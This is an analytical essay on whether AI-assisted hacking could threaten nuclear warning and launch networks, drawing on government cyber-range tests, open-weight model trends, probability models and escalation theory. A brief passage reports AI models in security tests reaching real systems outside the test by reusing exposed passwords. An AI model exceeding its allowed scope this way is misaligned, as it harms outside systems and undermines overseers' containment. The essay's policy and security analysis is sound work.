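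Two months later, the situation had changed. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase in several sectors since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking tools, which security testers had developed to check their clients' defences, with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to better ones. The tools worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run. One was reportedly used to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

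The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools were also "noisy", or easy to detect, though future ones might be quieter.

This is strong evidence that AI has made attacks more frequent, but much weaker evidence about how powerful they have become. Organisations can report only the attacks they notice. A careful operation by an intelligence service, using a flaw nobody else knew about, might not appear in the NCSC's figures.

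In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks and judged 80 of them nationally significant (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). Most successful attackers relied on known flaws, stolen credentials or deception. The agency's head, Richard Horne, expected an unprecedented rise in incidents, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could now find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026).

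Horne spoke a month before AISI published the Zero Energy results, in which models devised new techniques. The NCSC's response to them, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The two statements are compatible because most attackers will use the easiest method that works, and old weaknesses are usually easier to use than new ones are to find. Nuclear networks probably have fewer easy weaknesses, so an attacker would have more reason to look for a new one.

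Among likely attackers, governments have the strongest motive to make that effort. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. It considers China best placed to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure. But in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers it unlikely that AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want. A government that has avoided interfering with a rival's nuclear warning system for fear of the consequences would still have that reason for restraint.

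### Half a year behind

The strongest AI models are "closed", meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. The developer can monitor customers, refuse dangerous requests and ban people who misuse the model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards than AISI's test version had, and reserves a more permissive version for approved security specialists.

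Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run a copy. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can often remove the safeguards and that developers cannot recall a model after release. In mid-2026, the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

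*Open-weight models*, an index of Epoch AI's research, put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. By then the leading open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

If open models remain four to seven months behind, people could download one as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned that the narrower gap did not indicate whether open models would match the sudden advances of spring 2026, let alone those since.

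Open models can also be very cheap to run. A full-length run on the 32-step range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so the price comparison makes it look better than it is, but an intruder could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one Claude run.

Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, then target anyone who has not yet installed it. The risk is therefore growing for organisations that take months to update their systems. These include military ones, as the missile-defence site with a flaw dating from 1990 showed.

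For a large nuclear power with thousands of trained hackers, open models mainly save time. They make a bigger difference to smaller states and criminal groups, which could never have assembled such a team, because the models supply some of the skill they lack. Lindsay expected only nuclear powers to attempt an attack, because other attackers would not have the protection of nuclear weapons if it came to light. Open models still make attacks by third parties more plausible.

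### Isolated, old and secret networks

In every AISI run, the model was already connected to its target at the start. If a nuclear network has no internet connection, someone has to carry the attack inside, perhaps in a doctored component or on a technician's laptop. Stuxnet crossed such a gap to reach Iran's enrichment plant. AI might help an attacker prepare the code or choose whom to deceive, but the code would still have to be physically brought in.

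The gap also limits what AI can do once the code is inside. AISI cut Zero Energy off from the internet, but the models still received the result of each command before choosing the next. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), which take powerful computers to process. A fully isolated network has no connection to a data centre, so the attacker would have to plan every step in advance or smuggle in a model small enough to run on the equipment there. Either way, the attacker would lose much of the ability to experiment, which was decisive in Zero Energy.

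An early-warning network cannot be completely isolated, because it has to receive data from satellites and radars and send reports to commanders. Some of these links carry only data in a fixed format, which gives an intruder far fewer options than an ordinary internet connection would, but they are still possible entry points.

AI's effect on attacks against old equipment is harder to assess. Some of this equipment, like the Scud missile's mechanical guidance system, has no software to attack. Other equipment runs programs written for the military decades ago, and an AI model's training data probably contains few similar examples. That would be a handicap, though perhaps a modest one if the intruder had stolen a copy of the program. The best models do very well on AISI's exercises, which include reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). Modernisation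 could make unfamiliarity less of an obstacle, since newer US nuclear communications work more like the internet.

Secrecy has traditionally forced intruders to study a network for a long time before they act. The Zero Energy runs suggest that AI could shorten this work, because the models learned how an unfamiliar network behaved by testing it. But the range consisted largely of standard commercial software, which is well documented in public, and failed experiments had no consequences. An intruder in a nuclear network would have neither advantage, and a single odd message on a live warning system might lead an officer to call in investigators.

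Cooling Tower, the industrial range, resembles a radar station or launch site more than an office network does, because its computers control physical equipment. AI succeeded in three of ten attempts there, so it can sometimes get through such a system. But Cooling Tower had no human operators, and radar crews would notice if their equipment behaved strangely. None of the ranges tested whether a model could keep falsified data consistent with what such crews can see.

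### When do more attempts help?

Cheap AI might eventually defeat any network through persistence if its attempts are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt on a nuclear network has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 1% for 10 attempts and 63% for 1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, so 1,000 attempts at that price would cost $168,000, a trivial sum for a government.

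However, the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because they may all meet the same physical barrier. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any route across the gap exists, and each attempt has a 2% chance of finding the route if it does. The average chance for a single attempt is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is now only about 5%. Further attempts barely raise that chance, because in the other 95% of cases no route exists.

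The risk of discovery also limits intruders. Suppose the attempts are again independent, but each has a 1% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the intruder out for good. Each attempt is now ten times as likely to end the campaign in failure as in success, so even an intruder who keeps trying until one or the other happens would have only about a 9% chance of success.

| Attempts | Independent | One shared barrier | Discovery ends the campaign |
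|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 5% | 9% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 5% | 9% |

Attacking more often only moves the intruder down the table, but more powerful AI could change the assumptions behind it by finding a route nobody had noticed or making each attempt harder to detect. If the chance of discovery fell from 1% to 0.1% per attempt, the limit in the last column would rise from 9% to 50%. By this reasoning, an AI that was twice as good at hiding would worry the defenders of a nuclear network more than one that cost half as much. The flat evasion scores in Irregular's tests are therefore mildly reassuring, although the tests compare only two models from one company.

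### Likelier openings

Making many attempts helps an intruder much more against the organisations around a nuclear network than against the network itself. There are many of these organisations, they have different weaknesses, and most need an internet connection to do their work. If an intruder had an independent 1% chance of getting into each of 200 suppliers, the chance of getting into at least one would be 87%.

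Unal and Lewis worried about suppliers and contractors long before AI agents could hack. A contractor's files might include wiring diagrams, software or maintenance schedules. These would help with the reconnaissance that Lindsay considered demanding, though they would not let an intruder control anything. An AI model could also read millions of stolen pages much faster than a team of analysts and pick out the few that describe a warning system. An intruder with a copy of the right software could practise attacking it on their own computers, where failed attempts would alert nobody.

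Intruders can also reach an isolated network through a supplier, because even an isolated network needs equipment and updates from outside. An intruder could alter an update at the supplier and wait for the military to install it. The military would probably test the update first, so the intruder would need to hide the change well, and greater skill would help more with that than a greater number of attempts.

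Intruders could also target commercial satellite data. NORAD's Pathfinder system uses some of this data, and a company that sells it to many customers needs ordinary networks to deliver it. An intruder who altered one commercial feed would be unlikely to succeed in faking a missile attack, since hundreds of other sensors would show no attack. The intruder might still make operators doubt the feed, or remove a useful check when other sensors were unavailable.

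Shared conventional systems may be the most exposed, because they have many users and some also carry nuclear data or orders. Hackers have already broken into one widely shared system, the US Air Force's Cloud One. Horne said in November that Russia was making sustained attempts to penetrate British military networks. He did not mention nuclear networks, but Britain is a nuclear power, and an intruder in a shared system may not know everything that passes through it.

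Automated attacks make that kind of accident more likely. A human team usually chooses its targets, but someone could tell an AI agent to get into as many military systems as possible and let it choose which ones. Agents can also go further than their operators intended. Martin reports that during security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

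## Could AI make left-of-launch attacks dependable?

AI could make a left-of-launch attack more likely to work, but no public evidence suggests that anyone could depend on one to stop a nuclear strike. A planner would need to know where the missiles are, when their owner is preparing to fire, whether any secret access to the launch network still works, and whether the attack has taken effect. AI is most useful for finding missiles and spotting preparations, because both involve searching large amounts of data. It can do less to confirm that an attack worked, because there may be little data.

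If a plan needs all four things to go right, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the plan has a 66% chance of success. If AI made the location and timing certain, that chance would rise only to 81%. Some attacks don't need all four. An air strike requires no secret access, and a cyber operation against a central launch system might work without anyone finding the launchers.

### Finding the missiles

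Satellites can find silos while they are being built, but missiles on trucks are much harder to find because they move. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave cameras in orbit with a usable view of land only about 30% of the time. Radar works at night and through cloud, but watching a large country takes many satellites. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a fleet of 21 large radar satellites would cost $33–46 billion to design and build and could image a given area only 20–40% of the time. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, but each covers about a hundredth as much ground, so matching that fleet would take roughly 2,100 of them and cost $10.5–21 billion before launch costs.

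All these satellites produce more images than analysts can study. AI can compare radar images, photographs and intercepted signals, and pick out the few places where a launcher might be. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, said on the podcast 80,000 Hours that this could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and therefore to bomb, by orders of magnitude. Bracken (2026) goes further in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, writing that AI, combined with hacked phones, drones and space sensors, can now track moving targets that nobody could reliably follow until recently, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to the phone apps that American insurers use to monitor how their customers drive. Those customers agree to be monitored in return for a discount, but a missile crew can avoid being tracked through its phones by leaving them at the base.

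Even a tiny error rate can produce many false targets when almost every vehicle on the road is harmless. Fetter and Sankaran note that an algorithm that mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for each real one. That ratio implies a million other vehicles per launcher, so there would be fewer false targets in a region with less traffic. They also describe an experimental US Air Force program that recognised missiles well under ideal conditions. Its accuracy fell to 25% when the sensor viewed several missiles from nearly overhead, but the program's estimate of its own accuracy was still 90%.

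That test became public in 2021, and image recognition has improved greatly since. But better software does not help if the attacker has never seen what the software needs to recognise, and a state can keep its best decoys and camouflage hidden until a war. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary lorry.

The best recent evidence comes from the air war against Iran that began in February 2026. The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that the number of launchers had barely changed after a week of intensive strikes, even though Iran had lost 80% of its air defences. Sources in a report carried by KQ2, an American television station, said Iranian crews had managed to fire and then move, which made their launchers hard to track. These reports do not show how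 much AI contributed to the search, but the Pentagon started using AI to analyse drone footage in 2017, so a complete lack of AI is unlikely to explain the difficulty. Russia and China have more territory to hide missiles in, and an attacker could not count on destroying their air defences first.

### Spotting launch preparations

The public evidence that AI can spot launch preparations consists mostly of plans. SpaceNews' *Countering missile threats ‘left of launch’* (April 2026) reported that US agencies and companies were developing tools to disrupt missiles before launch. According to Developments Today's *Missile defense is expanding into the pre-launch window*, which summarises the discussion SpaceNews covered, participants wanted to combine photographs with radar, infrared and laser scans to tell routine activity at a site from preparations to fire. The head of the agency building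 the Pentagon's new missile-tracking satellites said the agency's operational job begins at launch.

In September 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for AI that could merge sensor data and intelligence reports into a continuous picture of missile and space threats, and display results within five seconds. According to the request, quoted in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck 2026), existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". The request covers missile threats in general and is mainly evidence of what the Pentagon lacks. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 Reuters report about secret research into using AI to anticipate North Korean launches, but the existence of this research does not show that the method works.

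False alarms are a serious problem because missile crews rehearse. Suppose a state drives its launchers out for exercises 200 times a year and prepares a real attack once in 20 years. Software that recognised the real attack but misread 1% of the exercises would raise 40 false alarms for each true one. Acting on a false alarm would mean attacking another country's missiles when it was not preparing to launch them, and might expose the attacker's secret access. A crisis makes a real launch more likely, but it also gives the owner a reason to move launchers out of their garrisons for safety, which can look like preparation for an attack.

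### Keeping secret access alive

A cyber weapon can stop working at any time because the target can fix the flaw it relies on, often without knowing that anyone had found it. If a route into a network has a 5% chance of closing each month, the chance that it still works after a year is 0.95¹², or about 54%.

AI could help an attacker by finding replacement routes. With three independent routes, the chance that at least one stays open for the year rises to 90%. But the defender can also use AI to find and fix flaws. If that raised each route's chance of being closed to 20% a month, a single route would have only a 7% chance of staying open for the year, and the chance that at least one of three stayed open would be 19%.

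So far, the public evidence that AI can find such flaws comes from simulated company networks and ordinary cyberattacks, not from missile networks.

A planner also has to know that the access still works on the day of the attack, but each check creates activity that defenders might notice. Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker cannot test the weapon itself on the real network, because the owner might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. The attacker has to practise on a copy, which will only be as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a secret system. AI might help build the copy from stolen documents, but it would have to guess anything the documents left out.

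Experience from conventional wars also suggests caution. Just before invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia disabled many of the modems that connected customers to the ViaSat satellite network. Intruders attacked satellite systems more than 100 times later in the war, but never with the same sophistication. Fetter and Sankaran infer that such attacks may work only once, and best when nobody expects them. They also recount that in 2011 American planners considered cyber attacks on air defences to support the air strikes on Libya and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, but decided against them both times.

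### Knowing whether the attack worked

Even though bombing leaves visible damage, the United States and Israel could not agree on how many Iranian missiles and launchers they had destroyed. In March 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, and that bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third. In early April, according to Israel Hayom (2026), the United States judged that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, while Israel estimated that 20–25% were still in operation. The estimates differed mainly because Israel counted launchers trapped in tunnels as out of action and the United States did not.

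The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, notes that the Pentagon gave a more positive account, possibly because it counted launches instead of launchers. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said ballistic missile attacks on US forces were down 90%. But a crew may hold its fire to save missiles or avoid detection, so fewer launches do not prove that the launchers are gone. By May, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* reports that Iran had kept about 70% of its mobile launchers.

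A cyber operation is even harder to assess, because a launcher with disabled electronics looks the same from above as one that nobody has ordered to fire. In *Golden Dome’s cyber protection must be a design choice, not an afterthought*, Wilmer and Moore (2026) warn that attacks on US missile defences could pass for sensor noise or operator error, leaving the defenders unsure whether anything was wrong. Wilmer runs a cybersecurity company and has a commercial interest in the warning, but the point is sound. It also applies to the attacker, who may be just as unsure whether the operation has caused a fault.

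The attacker's code could report whether the attack worked, but it can monitor only part of the system. Suppose an attack works 90% of the time, and the code reports success every time it works but also in half of the failures, because the fault is in a part it cannot monitor. A report of success then raises the probability that the attack worked from 90% to only about 95%. A defender who had found the code could also make it send a false report. AI could look for other signs, such as repair crews or unusual radio traffic, but there are few if any known examples of disabled nuclear launchers to train it on.

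### Stopping 20 missiles

Suppose an opponent has 20 missiles and an attack has a 90% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and on average two missiles would still launch. At 99% per missile, the chance of stopping them all is 82%. Larger arsenals are much harder to stop completely. The arsenal in the last column below is close in size to China's new silo fields, which The Washington Times puts at more than 350 missiles.

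| Chance of stopping each missile | Chance of stopping all 20 | All 100 | All 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 70% |

The result is different if every missile depends on the same flawed part, such as one launch-control program. An attack with a 90% chance of exploiting the flaw has a 90% chance of stopping all 20 missiles and a 10% chance of stopping none. It still stops 18 on average, but the 10% chance that all 20 launch compares with only about a 4% chance that five or more launch when failures are independent. The size of the arsenal no longer matters either, because the attack is as likely to stop 350 missiles with the same flaw as it is to stop 20. A shared flaw is therefore the most valuable thing AI could find for an attacker.

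Proving that an attack works at least 90% of the time would be very difficult. Planners would need 29 successful tests in a row to be 95% confident of it, and 299 to be equally confident that the attack works at least 99% of the time. Interceptors, by contrast, can be fired at practice missiles. America's long-range interceptors have failed many of those tests, but planners at least know about the failures.

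A cyber weapon also cannot replace interceptors, because a defender needs them most when the cyber weapon fails. Suppose a defender has 20 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of hitting. If an attack on a shared flaw fails and all 20 missiles launch, about two get through. If the defender had trusted the cyber weapon and bought only five interceptors, 15 or 16 would get through. Nobody can know beforehand whether the attack will work, so the defender needs nearly as many interceptors with the cyber weapon as without it. The defender could safely buy fewer only if the attack succeeded or failed on each missile independently, because there would then be about a 99% chance that five or fewer launched.

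Combining the two still raises the chance that no missile gets through, from 12% to 82% if failures are independent and there are enough interceptors. But Todd Harrison told The Washington Times that electronic disruption may have uncertain effects in combat, even if it works at first, because opponents adapt.

### Which missiles are hardest to stop?

| Missile | Can an attacker find it? | Signs of a coming launch | What AI might add |
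|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuelled, on a truck | Often, once it is in the open | Crews loading fuel | Quicker recognition of preparations |
| Solid-fuelled, on a truck | Sometimes | Launcher leaves its garrison | A smaller search area |
| Solid-fuelled, in a silo | Yes | Very few | New flaws in the launch controls |
| On a submarine at sea | Rarely | Very few | Better detection of faint signals |

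Liquid-fuelled missiles are the easiest to catch before launch if crews have to fuel them first, but some countries can store theirs fuelled, as Russia does in its silos. North Korea is moving towards missiles that give less warning. The Heritage Foundation's *North Korea* records the first successful test of the Hwasong-17, a huge liquid-fuelled missile carried on a truck, in November 2022. Five months later, North Korea tested the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which needs no fuelling before launch.

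Silos used to protect missiles even when an enemy knew where the silos were. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance in 2017. Such an attack would be a nuclear first strike, so it is no use to a government trying to prevent nuclear war.

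Lieber and Press expect countries with small arsenals to have the most trouble protecting them. A small arsenal has fewer missiles to find, and probably fewer separate control systems to break into. Large nuclear powers spread their weapons among different kinds of launcher. If an attacker had a 90% chance of exploiting a shared flaw in each of three separate forces, the chance of stopping all three would be 73%, and a single failure would leave an entire force able to fire.

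### Could AI threaten a second strike?

If these tools improved enough, they might threaten even a large nuclear power's ability to strike back after an attack. The think tank RAND reported that AI promised to rapidly improve one country's ability to target another's nuclear weapons, according to Government Executive (2018). Shanahan adds that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

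Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford fleets of radar satellites, underwater drones and space-based interceptors. Pimpale imagines a $1 million missile that takes a $10 million interceptor to stop, which favours the side building missiles. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the advantage would reverse. But that would be a hundredfold cut, and the tenfold cut Pimpale predicts would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile.

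The argument also depends on finding submarines. Pimpale expects that radar satellites can, in certain conditions, detect the wakes submarines leave on the surface. Fetter and Sankaran answer that a submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, makes no detectable surface waves, and that radar operators could detect even a shallow, fast one only if they already knew where to look. Pimpale would also use laser satellites, which need clear weather, and drones to follow the submarines that the satellites found. Cyber operations are a smaller part of the plan. Pimpale thinks nobody is likely to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but that AI could find flaws that help to confuse or delay it.

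Defenders can respond, often cheaply. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald, 2023) finds that simple changes in how crews operate can keep mobile missiles safe from tracking today. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li doubted that a proposed US space radar could follow China's DF-31 missiles if China took fairly simple precautions, but thought the missiles' survival was still uncertain because the US arsenal was so large. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who joined him on the podcast, suggested nets over roads, decoys, faster launchers and underwater loudspeakers that play recordings of submarines.

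States can also add independent communication links. An attacker with a 90% chance of cutting each of five links would cut all five 59% of the time, and one with a 50% chance would succeed only 3% of the time. Some forces may be able to retaliate without any link. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that NATO's defenders already do.

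Whether these measures are enough depends largely on how fast AI improves. The essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that past weapons developed slowly enough for rivals to protect their forces. It asks readers to imagine that the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, before the Soviet Union had any nuclear submarines. Winter-Levy accepted that fast progress could open such dangerous windows. He added that rivals might not notice if a country became much better at analysing the intelligence it already collected.

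The satellites and interceptors that Pimpale discusses would take years to build, in plain view, so rivals would have time to add weapons or hide the ones they have better. They would have much less warning of an AI that finds software flaws. The best open models are only about half a year behind the closed ones, so a rival could soon search its own networks for flaws with similar tools, but repairing and retesting a nuclear launch system might take much longer. A temporary advantage for the attacker therefore seems more likely in cyber operations than in the search for submarines.

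The value of such an opening depends on what a leader wants from it. Winter-Levy described two schools of thought. Most academics think that destroying 90% of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If a nuclear strike is already coming, stopping even part of it could save millions of lives, so an unproven cyber weapon may be worth trying. Using one to start a war is much riskier, because the leader could not have tested it on the real target, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

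## Could a cyber attack on nuclear networks lead to nuclear use?

A cyber attack on nuclear networks could lead to nuclear use, but the evidence comes from theory and wargames. Nobody has publicly documented such an attack on a nuclear power during a crisis, and cyber operations against other targets have rarely made crises more violent. In a wargame with 115 teams, every team that used nuclear weapons had a cyber weapon that could disable the enemy's launch network, and none of the teams that only feared such a weapon used nuclear weapons.

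A cyber attack could contribute to all three routes to nuclear use that Schneider describes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose nuclear weapons because they expect to gain something or avoid a defeat. In inadvertent escalation, they mean to fight only a conventional war, but its side effects push them into nuclear use. Accidental use can result from a misunderstood order or a failed safety device, without leaders choosing it.

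### Use it or lose it

The oldest argument is that a state may strike first because it fears losing its ability to retaliate. Suppose a government finds an intruder in the network that carries its launch orders. It cannot tell how far the intruder has got, so it has to consider that its missiles might not receive a later order. If it also believes that an enemy strike is coming, it may prefer to fire while it still can. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, that the superpowers could become so afraid of their own weakness that they "take seriously the need to strike first".

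Acton (2020) argues in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that fear of a disabling cyber attack could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even if the intruder could not disable anything.

Still, fear alone is not enough to make firing first look sensible, because firing first makes nuclear war certain, while waiting leaves a chance of peace. Suppose a leader assigns a value of 0 to peace, −80 to a nuclear war that the leader's own country starts, and −100 to an enemy first strike with no chance to reply. Firing first is better only if the leader puts the chance of an enemy strike above 80%. Finding an intruder in a nuclear network might raise that estimate, but probably not above 80% unless the crisis was already desperate.

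The pressure to use nuclear weapons is likely to be greatest on a country with few of them and a much stronger enemy. Schneider thinks it would take little to push such a country into using them. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens a pre-emptive nuclear war if its leaders expect a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects". That phrase is not limited to nuclear attacks, so Pyongyang might apply it to a cyber attack on its command network.

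Discovering an intruder could instead persuade a government to compromise. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that the government learns it is weaker than it had thought.

### When a conventional attack looks nuclear

James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, is more concerned about wars in which neither side intends to use nuclear weapons. Because of entanglement, an enemy has a good military reason to attack sensors and links that nuclear forces also use. In *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), Acton argues that a conventional war could therefore wear down a country's nuclear command system even if the enemy cared only about the conventional fighting.

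*Escalation through Entanglement* identifies two ways a cyber attack on nuclear networks could lead to nuclear use. In a "misinterpreted warning", the victim mistakes the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike. In a "damage-limitation window", the victim fears it will soon lose the sensors and links it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, for example by intercepting missiles, and acts before that happens.

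In a war over Taiwan, China might hack American networks to slow the arrival of US ships and aircraft. Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) warns that such an operation could affect command systems that also matter to US nuclear forces. American officers would then find an intruder in a system they rely on to detect or respond to a nuclear attack, and would have to guess what the intruder wanted.

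Physical attacks on shared systems carry the same risk, but Acton's 2020 article adds three mistakes that are peculiar to cyber operations:

- The victim could mistake spying for an attack.
- Malicious code meant for a conventional system could spread by accident to a nuclear one.
- The victim could blame the wrong country for a third party's operation.

A missile aimed at one radar does not copy itself into the next, and its flight path usually shows where it came from.

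Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, note that even a state that correctly recognises an intrusion as preparation for an attack might start a war by using force first to prevent it. They consider a crisis between the United States and China in which either side might discover the other inside its nuclear network.

The Russian experts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov also write in *Entanglement* that even a local war could escalate quickly and unintentionally into a global nuclear war. They think politicians and officers, including Russian ones, underestimate the danger because they assume any escalation would be deliberate.

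Others think entanglement is less dangerous and might even help keep the peace. The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing?* points out that the United States and other countries have struck weapons that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and no nuclear war followed. Leaders might also decide that attacking such systems is too risky, which the think tank calls "deterrence through entanglement".

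This is less reassuring for warning networks than for weapons, because a country that loses one bomber still has the others, but losing a central warning system may leave it unable to tell whether an attack is under way. Entanglement also deters only attackers who know about it, and an intruder in a shared network may not know that nuclear forces use it too.

### An advantage that nobody can reveal

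Political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay worry most about an intrusion that the victim never finds. Nuclear weapons deter partly because their owners can show them off. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign officers, which did little to help anyone defend against them. But an enemy who learns enough about a cyber weapon to believe the threat usually learns enough to block it, so Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber weapons are better for "winning" than for "warning". Stuxnet, for example, took years to develop, and software makers closed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

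A state that has secretly disabled an opponent's launch network has an advantage it cannot use in negotiations. It sees no need to back down, and neither does the opponent, which believes its missiles still work.

An example shows how this can prevent a deal. Suppose A and B both want a province worth 100 points to each of them. Each would lose 10 points by fighting a war and has a 50% chance of winning the whole province. War is then worth 50 − 10 = 40 points to each, so both would accept any division that gives each side at least 40. A then finds a secret way to disable B's missiles, which raises A's chance of winning to 80% and makes war worth 80 − 10 = 70 points to A.

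| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will offer | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has no exploit | 40 | 60 | Yes |
| A has an exploit and keeps it secret | 70 | 60 | No |
| A reveals it and B cannot fix the flaw | 70 | 90 | Yes |
| A reveals it and B fixes the flaw | 40 | 60 | Yes |

A would prefer the outcome in the third row but has to expect the one in the fourth. It can reveal the exploit and lose its advantage, or keep the exploit secret and fight. A deal becomes impossible when A's hidden gain (30 points in this example) is greater than the combined losses from the war (20 points).

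Nuclear war would be far worse for either side than losing a province, so there should nearly always be a deal both prefer. The danger is that each side expects the other to back down out of fear. *A Game Theoretic Model of Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Soper, 2017), written at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, models this as a game of chicken. Each side can stand firm or submit, and if both stand firm, both launch. Soper then gives one or both sides a left-of-launch cyber weapon that may stop the other's missiles.

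A weapon with a high enough chance of working makes standing firm the better choice whatever the opponent does. The threshold is

p* = (s − d) / [(s − d) + (w − c)],

where *w* is the value of winning, *c* of a compromise, *s* of submitting and *d* of nuclear war. If these are worth 10, 0, −10 and −1,000 points, the threshold is 990/1,000, or 99%. Soper likewise expects the threshold to be close to 100% in a real nuclear stand-off, because the difference between submitting and nuclear war is so much greater than the difference between winning and compromising. A sensible leader would therefore stand firm only with an almost perfect weapon, and planners would struggle to prove that they had one.

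But leaders act on what they believe about the weapon, and they could be wrong. In the game's balanced outcome with these values and no cyber weapons, each side stands firm 1% of the time, so both stand firm in 0.01% of crises. Suppose A wrongly believes that its secret weapon is good enough and always stands firm, while B doesn't know about the weapon and behaves as before. Both sides now stand firm in 1% of crises, 100 times as often. If the weapon works 60% of the time, B's missiles get through and both countries suffer a nuclear attack in 0.4% of crises, 40 times the original risk.

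If the weapon worked 99.5% of the time, the risk of a two-sided nuclear war would halve, to 0.005%. But A would still fire nuclear weapons in 1% of crises. The 0.005% figure excludes one-sided nuclear attacks, which Soper's model counts as wins for the attacker.

B might also find the intruder. Gartzke and Lindsay consider what happens if B discovers a break-in, or wrongly thinks it has:

| | B's network is secure | A has broken in |
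|---|---|---|
| B notices nothing | Ordinary deterrence | B overrates its strength; war is more likely |
| B finds a problem it cannot fix | A can bluff, or B may fire early | A can demand concessions, or B may fire early |
| B finds a problem and fixes it | Distrust grows | Distrust grows |

Even a successful repair can worsen relations, because B now has evidence of A's hostile intentions. B may infer the same intentions from a false alarm.

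Gartzke and Lindsay think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state facing a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The strong state is likely to break into the weak one's nuclear networks as insurance against war, and the weak state may go to the brink of war because it does not know that its weapons are useless. But they describe the risk of nuclear war as tiny and think that cyber operations against nuclear command raise it only slightly.

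### Could someone else start the war?

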